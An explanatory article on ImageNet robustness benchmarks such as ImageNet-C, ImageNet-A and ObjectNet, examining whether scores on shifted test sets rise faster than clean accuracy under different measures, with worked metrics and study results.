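# Why scores on corruption and adversarially selected image tests can rise faster than ImageNet accuracy, and which benchmarks best track progress

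## What do clean, corruption and adversarially selected tests measure?

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "goldfish", "school bus" or "acorn". A program that does this, called a classifier or model, learns from a large set of labelled images, and researchers then test it on other images. A benchmark is a dataset and scoring rule that a field shares for such tests. ImageNet has been the main benchmark for image classification since the early 2010s, and most papers sum up a model by the percentage of ImageNet's validation images that it labels correctly.

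ImageNet's validation images closely resemble its training images. From about 2019, researchers added test sets of deliberately different images, such as blurred and noisy pictures, drawings, and photographs that an earlier model had misclassified. As models grew and trained on more data, scores on several of these harder tests rose far more than ImageNet scores, and some researchers came to see the harder tests as the better measure of progress. To judge whether they are, we need to know what each test contains and how its score comes about.

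### ImageNet and clean accuracy

ImageNet began in 2009 as an attempt to collect pictures for most of the nouns in WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the source of that count, documents the annual competition run on a subset of the collection. In the literature on robustness, "ImageNet" nearly always means that subset, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (exactly 50 per class) and 100,000 test images. No class contains another, but some are very similar. For example, 120 of them are breeds of dog.

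The organisers collected candidate images by searching several image search engines for each class's synonyms, in English and in other languages such as Chinese and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at the candidates alongside a definition of the class and marked those that contained the object. An image entered the dataset once enough workers agreed. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 wrong labels. But workers voted only on whether the named object was present. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a mug still has a single label, and a model that answers with one of the other objects is marked wrong.

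For each image, a model computes a score for every class. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the five highest-scoring classes. The ImageNet competition ranked entrants by top-5 error, but top-1 accuracy later became the usual measure. Clean accuracy usually means top-1 accuracy on the unmodified validation images.

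ImageNet's validation set customarily serves as the test set, although validation images are normally used to tune a model before testing. This is because the organisers have kept every year's test labels secret except the first year's, so getting a test score requires a submission to their server, while anyone can compute a validation score. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced the widely used VGG networks, already used the validation set as the test set for most of its experiments. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) does the same and sets aside 50,000 training images for tuning.

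ImageNet accuracy became the field's measure of progress partly because it was convenient and partly because researchers believed that a better ImageNet model is a better vision model generally. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested this belief systematically in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, using 16 networks and 12 other image classification datasets. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new task was 0.99 when they kept each network's learned features fixed, and 0.96 when they trained the whole network further on the new task. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay on the history of benchmarks from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, draws a narrower lesson from the ImageNet years, which is that the ranking of models carried over from one dataset to another but the accuracy figures did not. Relying on ImageNet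 accuracy was reasonable in 2018, but sixteen networks from one period are limited evidence for trusting it indefinitely.

The tests that followed all involve a distribution shift, which is a difference between the images a model trained on and the images researchers test it on. A test set with such a shift is called out-of-distribution, and a model's accuracy on it is called shifted accuracy. The shift is synthetic if a computer altered existing images, and natural if the test set consists of unmodified photographs or of pictures from another source.

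### ImageNet-C

A corruption benchmark is a test set that researchers make by adding noise, blur, weather effects or compression to existing test images. The standard case is ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote 15 image-altering procedures in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
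- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each procedure runs on all 50,000 validation images at five severities, from barely visible damage to damage that nearly hides the picture. Together, the procedures produce 75 corrupted versions of each image, or 3.75 million test images in total. Where possible, they include some randomness, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

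The corruption test therefore has the same photographs and labels as the clean test, and only the pixels differ. Any label error in the validation set reappears 75 times.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) so that researchers could tune their methods without using the test corruptions. Some later work counts these as part of the benchmark. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025), for example, lists 19 corruption types. Averages over 15 and 19 types are not directly comparable. The rules allow training on any other data but discourage training on the test corruptions. This condition is hard to keep when models learn from web pictures, many of which are already blurred or compressed.

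The usual score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Write $E^{f}_{s,c}$ for the top-1 error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error adds up the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 competition:

$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^{f}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}.$$

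Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. The division is there because some corruptions are much harder than others.

Two corruptions illustrate how mCE is calculated. Averaged over severities, AlexNet mislabels 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise and 56.5% of those with altered brightness. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that became the field's standard medium-sized model, mislabels about 70.9% and 32.2%. Dividing its error rates by AlexNet's gives corruption errors of 70.9/88.6 = 80% and 32.2/56.5 = 57%. If these were the only two corruptions, its mCE would be their mean, 68.5%; over all 15 it is 76.7%. A one-point cut in brightness error lowers that corruption error by 1.8 points, while a one-point cut in noise error lowers its corruption error by only 1.1, so mCE gives more weight to progress on the corruptions that AlexNet already handled best. Because AlexNet's mean error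 over the 15 corruptions is 79%, a one-point drop in mCE corresponds on average to a gain of about 0.8 points in accuracy on corrupted images.

A model can have a low mCE because it loses little accuracy when images degrade or because its clean error is already low. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative mCE, which compares the rise in a model's error from clean to corrupted images with AlexNet's rise. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises 47 points, from 23.9% to 70.9%, while AlexNet's rises 45 points, from 43.5% to 88.6%. ResNet-50 still labels far more noisy images correctly because its clean error is much lower. Its relative mCE over all corruptions is 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE up to that point. Larger and newer networks in the same paper did better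 on relative mCE too, with ResNeXt-101 at 80.1%.

### ImageNet-A

An adversarially selected test set consists of unmodified images chosen because a particular model, called the reference model, misclassified them. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) used ResNet-50 as the reference model for ImageNet-A, the standard example of such a test set.

"Natural Adversarial Examples", the paper that introduced ImageNet-A, used only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that any confusion between them would be a serious mistake. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is stronger evidence of a classifier's faults than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. The paper also excluded rare classes, classes that had changed since 2012 ("iPod"), classes that are often the backdrop of a picture ("valley") and classes that tend to appear together ("bee" and "honeycomb").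 Large numbers of pictures of the chosen classes were then downloaded from iNaturalist (where users post and identify wildlife photographs), Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and other sites, using labels and tags supplied by users.

The filter used two versions of ResNet-50, both pre-trained on ImageNet, a large general dataset. One was then fine-tuned, or trained further, on the 200 classes. The other had no further training, and the researchers used only its outputs for those classes. Each network classified ten crops of every picture. The researchers removed a picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

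Some confusions, such as Persian cat and lynx, appeared many times in the remaining images, so the team capped each confusion at 15 images. Graduate students who had memorised the class list then hand-picked the pictures that were clear, correctly labelled and free of objects from other classes, which left 7,500 images. For dragonflies, Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 pictures. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the cap left 1,452, and the students kept 80.

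The first networks tested on ImageNet-A all did poorly. DenseNet-121, which had no part in the filtering and has a clean accuracy of about 74%, scored 2.16%. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, and AlexNet scored 1.77%. Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes, and the team estimated that its graduate students would get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. Scores rose steeply with later designs, and the paper already reports one network at 28.2%.

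The filter removed 89% of the dragonfly pictures because a ResNet-50 had recognised the insect in at least one crop or had come fairly close. A score of 2% on the remainder therefore measures accuracy *given that the reference model failed*, not how often a model recognises dragonflies on iNaturalist. The low scores are informative because networks of other designs failed on the same pictures, so the mistakes were not specific to ResNet-50. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute many of them to shortcuts, such as recognising an object by its usual background or by colour and texture. Classifiers labelled different frames of one swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

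Neither ImageNet-C nor ImageNet-A measures robustness to adversarial examples in the older sense, although the title of the ImageNet-A paper, *Natural Adversarial Examples*, can give that impression. To create such an example, an algorithm computes a tiny change to an ordinary image's pixels, often too small for a person to notice, that makes one chosen model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich define adversarial robustness as performance under the worst small change tailored to the model, and corruption robustness as average performance under changes that take no account of the model. ImageNet-A tests neither, since its photographs are unaltered. Defence against computed perturbations is a separate research problem with its own benchmarks.

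### Four other shifted test sets

Both tests are extreme, one because its images are artificially damaged and the other because of how its images were selected. Four other test sets with natural shifts help show whether a gain on the first two reflects a broader improvement.

**ImageNetV2** is a set of 10,000 new images that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could, using Flickr photographs from the same years and Mechanical Turk workers. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images than on the original test set, but their ranking hardly changed.

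*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) describes a test set of household objects that paid workers photographed in their own homes, with background, rotation and camera angle chosen at random. The set has 50,000 images in 313 classes. On the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet, performance fell by 40–45%.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced **ImageNet-R**, a set of 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, origami, tattoos, toys and video-game graphics. ImageNet's annotators were told to leave such pictures out.

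**ImageNet-Sketch.** *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced this set of 50,000 black-and-white images, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes. The images came from Google searches for "sketch of" plus the class name. Wrong results were removed by hand, and classes left with too few images were filled with flipped and rotated copies.

### Three senses of "outpace"

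Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote in 2019 that the robustness gains of larger networks "substantially outpace their accuracy gains", and suggested that corruption robustness might measure future progress better than clean error does. They were partly concerned about what is now called saturation, when leading models score so close to the attainable maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. But "outpace" can mean at least three things.

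1. **More points gained.** Shifted accuracy rises by more percentage points than clean accuracy.
2. **A larger share of errors removed.** The model eliminates a greater fraction of its mistakes on the shifted test than on the clean one.
3. **A slope above 1.** On a graph with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical one, the line through the models climbs at more than one for one.

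The slope depends on the axes. On plain percentage axes, the slope between two models exceeds 1 exactly when the better model gained more points on the shifted test than on ImageNet, so for a single pair the third sense is equivalent to the first. Many researchers use the probit scale instead. It replaces an accuracy $\alpha$ by $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0 and one of 84% becomes roughly 1. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the step from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%.

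Take two invented models. Model A has 80% clean and 40% shifted accuracy, and model B has 90% and 52%.

| | Clean test | Shifted test | Does the shifted score outpace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 10 | 12 | Yes |
| Share of errors removed | 50% (20 → 10) | 20% (60 → 48) | No |
| Slope, plain axes | | 12/10 = 1.2 | Yes |
| Gain and slope, probit axes | 0.44 | 0.30 (slope 0.69) | No |

If the shifted scores were lower, near where ImageNet-A began, say 2% for A and 8% for B, and the clean scores stayed the same, B would gain only 6 points and remove only 6% of the shifted errors. Shifted accuracy would then not rise faster in either of the first two senses, but the probit slope would be 1.47. The second sense is stricter than the first as long as shifted accuracy starts below clean accuracy, because removing a larger fraction of a larger number of errors always gains more points, while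 a larger gain in points can come from removing a smaller fraction.

Real models produce the same disagreement. Recht and colleagues fitted a line to the ImageNetV2 scores of their models on plain axes and got

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11\times\text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%,$$

with a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 1.19 for the slope. By that standard progress on the new images was faster. Between AlexNet and the best model in their collection, original accuracy rose from 56.5% to 82.9% and new accuracy from 44.0% to 72.2%, which is 26.4 points against 28.2. Yet the better model removed 61% of AlexNet's errors on the original images and only 50% on the new ones, and for this pair the probit slope is 0.94. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fits their data better on probit axes than on plain ones. Later work calls this pattern, in which many models fall on one line after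 rescaling, accuracy on the line. A model's effective robustness is its shifted accuracy minus the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with the same clean accuracy.

In Hendrycks and Dietterich's comparison, performance improved faster on corrupted images than on clean ones, whether the gain is measured in accuracy points or as a share of errors removed. From ResNet-50 to ResNeXt-101, clean error fell from 23.9% to 21.0% and mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.7% to 62.2%. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on clean images and roughly 11 points on corrupted ones, while errors fell by about 12% and 19%, respectively. The slope is well above 1 whichever way the gains are plotted.

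## How much faster have the harder scores risen as models and datasets grew?

The networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich compared were trained on ImageNet's training set. Later in 2019, networks trained on much larger image datasets made bigger gains, especially on ImageNet-A.

### Noisy Student

In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) raised the best ImageNet accuracy from 86.4% to 88.4%. Their network also raised the best ImageNet-A accuracy from 61.0% to 83.7% and cut mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C from 45.7 to 28.3.

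Noisy Student is a method for learning from unlabelled images. Xie and colleagues first trained a network, the teacher, on ImageNet. The teacher then labelled images from JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million images whose own labels the team ignored. The team removed ImageNet's validation images from JFT and kept only images that a small ImageNet-trained network could classify with some confidence, which left 81 million distinct images. A second network, the student, learned from ImageNet and the newly labelled images together. During training, the team distorted the student's input images and randomly switched off parts of its network, so the student had to give the same answer for a distorted image that the teacher had given for the original. The student then became the teacher for the next round. After three rounds, the final network was EfficientNet-L2, with 480 million parameters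 (the adjustable numbers that a network learns).

The headline comparison needs two corrections, though neither changes the conclusion much. First, it mixes two versions of ResNeXt-101 WSL, a network trained on 3.5 billion tagged Instagram pictures. The 86.4% comes from a version that its developers had adjusted for a higher image resolution. The 61.0% and the mCE of 45.7 come from the unadjusted version, which scored 85.4% on clean images, so the matching gain in clean accuracy is 3 points, not 2. Second, the mCE of 28.3 was measured on images 299 pixels wide, and the 45.7 on images 224 pixels wide. At 224 pixels, Noisy Student's mCE is 30.0.

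A cleaner test is the same network with and without the method. Xie and colleagues also trained EfficientNet-L2 on ImageNet alone:

| | ImageNet only | With Noisy Student | Points gained | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85.5% | 88.4% | 2.9 | 20% |
| ImageNet-A accuracy | 49.6% | 83.7% | 34.1 | 68% |
| ImageNet-C accuracy (224 pixels) | 62.6% | 76.5% | 13.9 | 37% |

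Between the two networks, scores on the harder tests rise faster than clean accuracy in all three senses. The slope on probit axes is about 7 for ImageNet-A and about 3 for ImageNet-C.

The cause of the gains is less clear. Noisy Student adds images, but it also trains the network on distorted ones, which may by itself improve results on ImageNet-C. Some of the rise on ImageNet-A also came without extra images. Of two models trained only on ImageNet, ResNet-152 scores 77.8% on clean images and 6.1% on ImageNet-A, while EfficientNet-L2 scores 7.7 points higher on clean images and 43.5 points higher on ImageNet-A.

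### Varying data, training time and network size separately

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) separated these causes in a controlled experiment in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their paper is the main source for the claim that scale improves accuracy more on shifted images than on clean ones. They report that more data and larger models "disproportionately" improve performance on shifted images and new tasks, but improve ImageNet accuracy "only marginally".

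The researchers trained two networks, ResNet-50 and the deeper and three times wider ResNet-101x3. The pre-training images came from either ImageNet-21K, the fuller ImageNet collection with about 13 million images, or JFT. From each source they drew subsets of 1.28, 2.6, 5.2, 9 and 13 million images, and they trained on each subset for five lengths of time, from about 112,000 to 1.12 million steps of 1,024 images each. The shortest schedule therefore passes over the smallest subset 90 times. The longest passes over that subset 900 times, but over the full 13 million images only about 90 times. The researchers then gave every network the same brief fine-tuning on ImageNet, so that all of them chose among the same 1,000 classes, and tested them on the shifted sets without further adjustment.

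They also used two test sets made of video frames, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB. Each has a strict version in which an answer counts only if the network also correctly classifies the ten frames before and the ten after.

The table shows the share of errors removed. The first two columns compare training on the smallest subset for the shortest schedule with training on all 13 million images for the longest schedule. The last column compares ResNet-101x3 with ResNet-50, both trained on all 13 million images for the longest schedule.

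| Test set | More ImageNet-21K data and training (ResNet-101x3) | More JFT data and training (ResNet-50) | Larger network (ImageNet-21K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 32.3% | 30.3% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 31.6% | 23.8% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet-C | 38.7% | 30.8% | 28.2% |
| ObjectNet | 25.4% | 22.0% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet-Vid | 36.6% | 29.4% | 23.5% |
| YouTube-BB | 16.8% | 9.8% | 8.0% |

Djolonga and colleagues sum up the effect of more data and training as a cut of 20 to 30%, and that of a larger network as a cut of 5 to 20%, but their individual figures vary more widely. With more data and training, the cuts on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-Vid were larger than 30%, while the cut on YouTube-BB was below 20%, at only 14.0% in its strict version. The larger network's advantage also depends heavily on the amount of training data. It ranged from about −2% to 11% with 1.28 million ImageNet-21K images,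 but was always at least 8% with 13 million. It reached 30.5% on ImageNet-C with the larger dataset and a mid-length schedule of 457,000 steps.

Training too long without adding data increased error. On the smallest ImageNet-21K subset, ResNet-101x3 made 4.9% more errors on ImageNetV2 after the longest schedule than after the shortest, and 3.7% more on ObjectNet. With 5.2 million images, the middle schedule cut ImageNet-C error by 29.5%, but training for 1.12 million steps cut it by only 16.0%. Djolonga and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training images that do not hold elsewhere. Networks trained on JFT images overfitted much less. After the longest schedule on 5.2 million JFT images, ResNet-101x3 made 21.5% fewer ImageNet-C errors than ResNet-50, compared with 3.1% fewer on the same number of ImageNet-21K images.

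### Is the improvement disproportionate?

Djolonga and colleagues charted the error reductions for their shifted sets but not for the ImageNet validation set, which is the comparison needed to support "disproportionately". ImageNetV2 is the nearest substitute. It repeats ImageNet's collection procedure, and the rankings of the paper's 39 models on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet have a correlation of 0.99.

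The harder sets mostly did not improve faster than ImageNetV2. More ImageNet-21K data and training removed almost the same share of errors on ImageNet-A (31.6%) as on ImageNetV2 (32.3%), and a smaller share on ObjectNet and YouTube-BB. Only ImageNet-C and ImageNet-Vid had a larger share removed than ImageNetV2. In the JFT runs, ImageNet-A improved clearly less than ImageNetV2, and ImageNet-C was level with it. With the larger network, ImageNet-A leads ImageNetV2 by 6 points in the table's last column, but not at the two shorter training schedules charted with the same 13 million images.

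Progress on the harder sets may compare even less favourably with progress on the original ImageNet validation images. If a model's error on ImageNetV2 fell from 40% to 27%, a cut of about 32%, its error on the original images would fall from about 28% to 16% on the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to their models. That is a cut of 42%, larger than on any shifted set in these experiments. This estimate is rough because the line was fitted to an earlier collection of models, and Djolonga's networks may not lie on it.

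The claim that scores on the harder tests have risen disproportionately is much better supported when progress is measured in percentage points, because networks start with more errors on those tests. Cutting errors by 30% adds 6 points of accuracy when the error rate is 20% and 22.5 points when it is 75%. The Djolonga experiments fit the claim well by this measure. When progress is measured by the share of errors removed, only the results on corrupted images and one set of video frames support the claim, and that support is weak.

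Noisy Student did pass the stricter test, removing 68% of errors on ImageNet-A and 20% of errors on clean images. One possible reason for the difference is the training method. Another is that EfficientNet-L2 already had 85.5% clean accuracy before the extra data, leaving little to gain.

### What larger networks learn about size, place and angle

To find out why scale helps, Djolonga and colleagues built a synthetic test called SI-SCORE (Synthetic Interventions on Scenes for Robustness Evaluation). They cut 614 objects from 62 ImageNet classes out of photographs and pasted them onto 867 plain nature backgrounds. Because they controlled the pasting, they could change one thing at a time:

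- size, from 1% to 100% of the image area
- location, over a grid of 441 positions
- rotation, at 18 angles and four sizes

That produced 611,608 images. For size and rotation, they divided a network's accuracy in each condition by its accuracy in its best condition, usually an upright object filling the frame. A network unaffected by size or rotation would score 100% in every condition.

When the number of ImageNet-21K images used for pre-training grew from 1.3 million to 13 million, ResNet-50's accuracy on objects covering about a tenth of the picture rose from 40% to 54% of its best. The larger ResNet-101x3 rose from 47% to 60%. The networks differed more on objects turned by 120 degrees, where ResNet-101x3 rose from 47% to 60% of its upright accuracy and ResNet-50 only from 51.5% to 53%. Accuracy also became more even across locations, with the largest gains at the edges of the picture.

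Djolonga and colleagues conclude that networks become less sensitive to all three factors as data and model size grow, and that the effect is stronger in the larger network. The rotation figures support this conclusion. For object size, the claim that the larger network benefits more is doubtful. On small objects, ResNet-50, which started lower, gained slightly more from the extra data than ResNet-101x3 did. On objects that filled half the frame or more, the larger network's relative accuracy fell by a few points.

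SI-SCORE plausibly explains why scale helps with photographs taken from odd angles or with the object small and off-centre, but it explains less about the scores in the earlier table. Handling such photographs better should help most on ObjectNet, where workers deliberately rotated household objects. Yet ObjectNet error fell less than error on ImageNet-C, whose objects mostly keep the size, place and angle they had in the clean photograph. The gains on noise and blur must therefore have another cause, which SI-SCORE cannot identify.

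### Does the number of images matter, or the size of the network?

A later comparison of finished models points more towards network size. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their tests included ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, colour changes, overlaid geometric masks and pasted objects. Despite the paper's title, none of these tests uses perturbations computed to fool a particular model. The score was the share of images that a model labelled correctly before the change and incorrectly after it, so high clean accuracy alone does not produce a good score. For ImageNet-R, which has no unaltered originals, they estimated this share from accuracy on comparable clean images.

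Across all six kinds of test, failure rates averaged 3.2 points lower for models with ten times as much training data and 13.4 points lower for models with ten times as many parameters. But large models usually train on large datasets. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of data shrank to 0.5 points and the effect of model size to 12.5.

This seems to contradict the Djolonga experiments, where more data from the same source brought large gains. But Djolonga and colleagues changed the number of images while keeping the source and training recipe fixed, whereas the 36 models differ in architecture, training method and image quality. The largest version of DINOv2, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest failure rate, at 10.3%. Two versions of SigLIP, trained on about 155 times as many images, nearly matched it. Among versions of CLIP,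 a model trained to match images with captions, those with the same architecture almost always did better with more data. These results suggest that more images help when they are of similar quality, and that differences in quality hide much of the effect across the field as a whole.

### Scores from 2015 to 2025

The most useful recent figures come from *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced a 7-billion-parameter vision model and compared it with its main rivals. DINOv3 and its predecessor DINOv2 are self-supervised, meaning they learned from images without labels or captions. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder learned from images paired with text, as CLIP did. ViT-G and ViT-22B learned from 3 to 4 billion labelled JFT images.

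| Model | Year | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 76.1% | 2.2% | – | – | 76.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 WSL | 2018 | 85.4% | 61.0% | – | – | 45.7 |
| EfficientNet-L2, ImageNet only | 2019 | 85.5% | 49.6% | – | – | 47.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 2019 | 88.4% | 83.7% | – | – | 30.0 |
| ViT-G | 2022 | 89.0% | 78.8% | 91.7% | 69.6% | – |
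| ViT-22B | 2023 | 89.5% | 83.8% | 94.3% | 74.3% | – |
| DINOv2 | 2023 | 87.3% | 81.7% | 81.1% | 66.4% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 2025 | 89.1% | 84.6% | 92.2% | 78.6% | 30.0 |
| Perception Encoder | 2025 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 92.2% | 80.2% | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 2025 | 88.4% | 86.9% | 91.1% | 79.0% | 19.6 |

The rows come from different procedures, so small gaps between old and new models mean little. The ImageNet-C figures through 2019 are mCE at 224 pixels. For the last four models, the DINOv3 team froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on top, using ImageNet's training images at 448 or 512 pixels. The two ViT rows come from a slightly different version of that procedure. Test resolution also affects scores, particularly on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

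Noisy Student and DINOv3 came out nearly six years apart and both have 88.4% clean accuracy, but DINOv3 does better on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. Its ImageNet-A accuracy is 86.9%, compared with 83.7% for Noisy Student. Its ImageNet-C error is 19.6, while Noisy Student's is 30.0, or 23.5% without the division by AlexNet's errors.

Most of the rise on ImageNet-A came by the end of 2019. Noisy Student scored 81.5 points higher than ResNet-50, and the best score since then, Perception Encoder's 89.0%, is only 5.3 points above Noisy Student's. That is within about a point of what Hendrycks and colleagues expected their graduate students to score, so ImageNet-A may itself be close to saturation. ObjectNet has more room for improvement, with a best score of 80.2%.

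For the effect of scale, the fairest comparison is between models of one family. From ViT-G to the much larger ViT-22B, clean accuracy rose by 0.5 points, ImageNet-A accuracy by 5.0 and ObjectNet accuracy by 4.7. As shares of the errors, those gains are 5%, 24% and 15%. The step from DINOv2 to DINOv3 changed the training as well as the size of the network, and it looks similar:

| | Points gained, DINOv2 to DINOv3 | Share of errors removed |
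|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.1 | 9% |
| ImageNetV2 | 1.9 | 9% |
| ImageNet-A | 5.2 | 28% |
| ImageNet-R | 10.0 | 53% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 5.9 | 17% |
| ObjectNet | 12.6 | 38% |

At this level, the harder scores also rise faster by the strict measure, which they mostly did not do in the Djolonga experiments. The exception is ImageNetV2, the test most like ImageNet.

The harder scores do not all rise together, though. SigLIP 2 beats DINOv2 by 1.8 points on clean images, 2.9 on ImageNet-A and 12.2 on ObjectNet, but its ImageNet-C error is higher, at 30.0 compared with 24.1. Perception Encoder likewise beats DINOv3 on every accuracy in the table but does worse on corruptions.

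### General-purpose multimodal models

Multimodal models, such as chatbots that accept pictures as well as text, were not built to sort images into ImageNet's classes and are not especially good at it. In one of the test formats in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 76.4% with ImageNet's original labels, about the same as ResNet-50, and 82.4% with corrected ones. GPT-4o worked zero-shot, without training on labelled examples for the task, while ResNet-50 was trained on 1.28 million of them. The version of GPT-4o tested dates from August 2024 and is several generations behind OpenAI's current models, so its score is weak evidence of how well the newest ones could do.

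Newer models do have paired scores on a different kind of test. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports zero-shot results on ordinary (in-distribution) and shifted (out-of-distribution) questions from 24 visual reasoning tasks, such as completing jigsaws, counting points and folding shapes. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% on the ordinary questions and 48.7% on the shifted ones, Gemini 4 Argon 87.6% and 73.0%, and GPT-6 Astra 92.6% and 80.6%. GPT-6 Astra therefore beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 31.9 points on the shifted questions and 21.3 on the ordinary ones. However, it made 62% fewer errors on the shifted questions and 74% fewer on the ordinary ones, and the slope of shifted against ordinary scores on probit axes is almost exactly 1.

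## How much of the difference comes from the percentage scale and from label errors?

A percentage point is easier to gain near the middle of the scale than near the top. A classifier at 50% accuracy nearly gets many images right, so a modest improvement corrects many of them, while at 90% few such images are left. Clean scores have been near the top of the scale for years while shifted scores were passing through the middle, so shifted scores could gain more points even if robustness had not changed. Wrong labels also distort the comparison because they keep clean accuracy from reaching 100%.

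### Difficulty and skill

Recht and colleagues proposed a simple model to explain why scores on two test sets fall on a straight line on probit axes. In this model, every image has a difficulty $\tau$, every classifier has a skill $s$, and the classifier labels the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. That probability is 50% when skill equals difficulty and 84% when skill is one unit higher.

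Suppose the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier's accuracy $\alpha$ is the average of $\Phi(s-\tau)$ over the images. Now $\Phi(s-\tau)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable $Z$ falls below $s-\tau$, or equivalently that $Z+\tau$ falls below $s$. The sum $Z+\tau$ is itself normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$, so

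$$\alpha=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

Let the old test set have mean $\mu_1$ and spread $\sigma_1$, and the new one $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2$. The classifier brings the same skill to both. Solving the old test's equation for $s$ and substituting it into the new test's equation gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{new}})=u\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{old}})+v,\qquad u=\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}},\qquad v=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}.$$

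This is a straight line on probit axes. If the new images are harder on average, $v$ is negative. If they also vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, $u$ is 1 and every classifier drops by the same distance on the probit scale. If the new images vary less in difficulty, $u$ is above 1, and if they vary more, it is below 1.

### When a harder test moves faster

The slope on ordinary percentage axes follows by differentiation. Write $z=\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{old}})$ and let $\varphi$ be the bell-shaped density of the standard normal distribution. Then

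$$\frac{d\alpha_{\text{new}}}{d\alpha_{\text{old}}}=\frac{u\,\varphi(uz+v)}{\varphi(z)}.$$

The density is highest at zero, which corresponds to 50% accuracy, and falls off equally on both sides. With $u=1$, the slope therefore exceeds 1 only when shifted accuracy is closer to 50% than clean accuracy is. If clean accuracy is above 50% and the shifted test is harder, this means the shifted score moves faster as long as the two accuracies add up to more than 100%.

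The table follows one improvement, from 76% to 88% clean accuracy, through tests of increasing difficulty, all with $u=1$.

| $v$ | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points gained | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the clean test) | 76% | 88% | 12 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 58.2% | 75.0% | 16.8 | 40% |
| −1 | 38.4% | 56.9% | 18.5 | 30% |
| −1.5 | 21.4% | 37.3% | 15.9 | 20% |
| −2 | 9.8% | 20.5% | 10.7 | 12% |
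| −3 | 1.1% | 3.4% | 2.3 | 2% |

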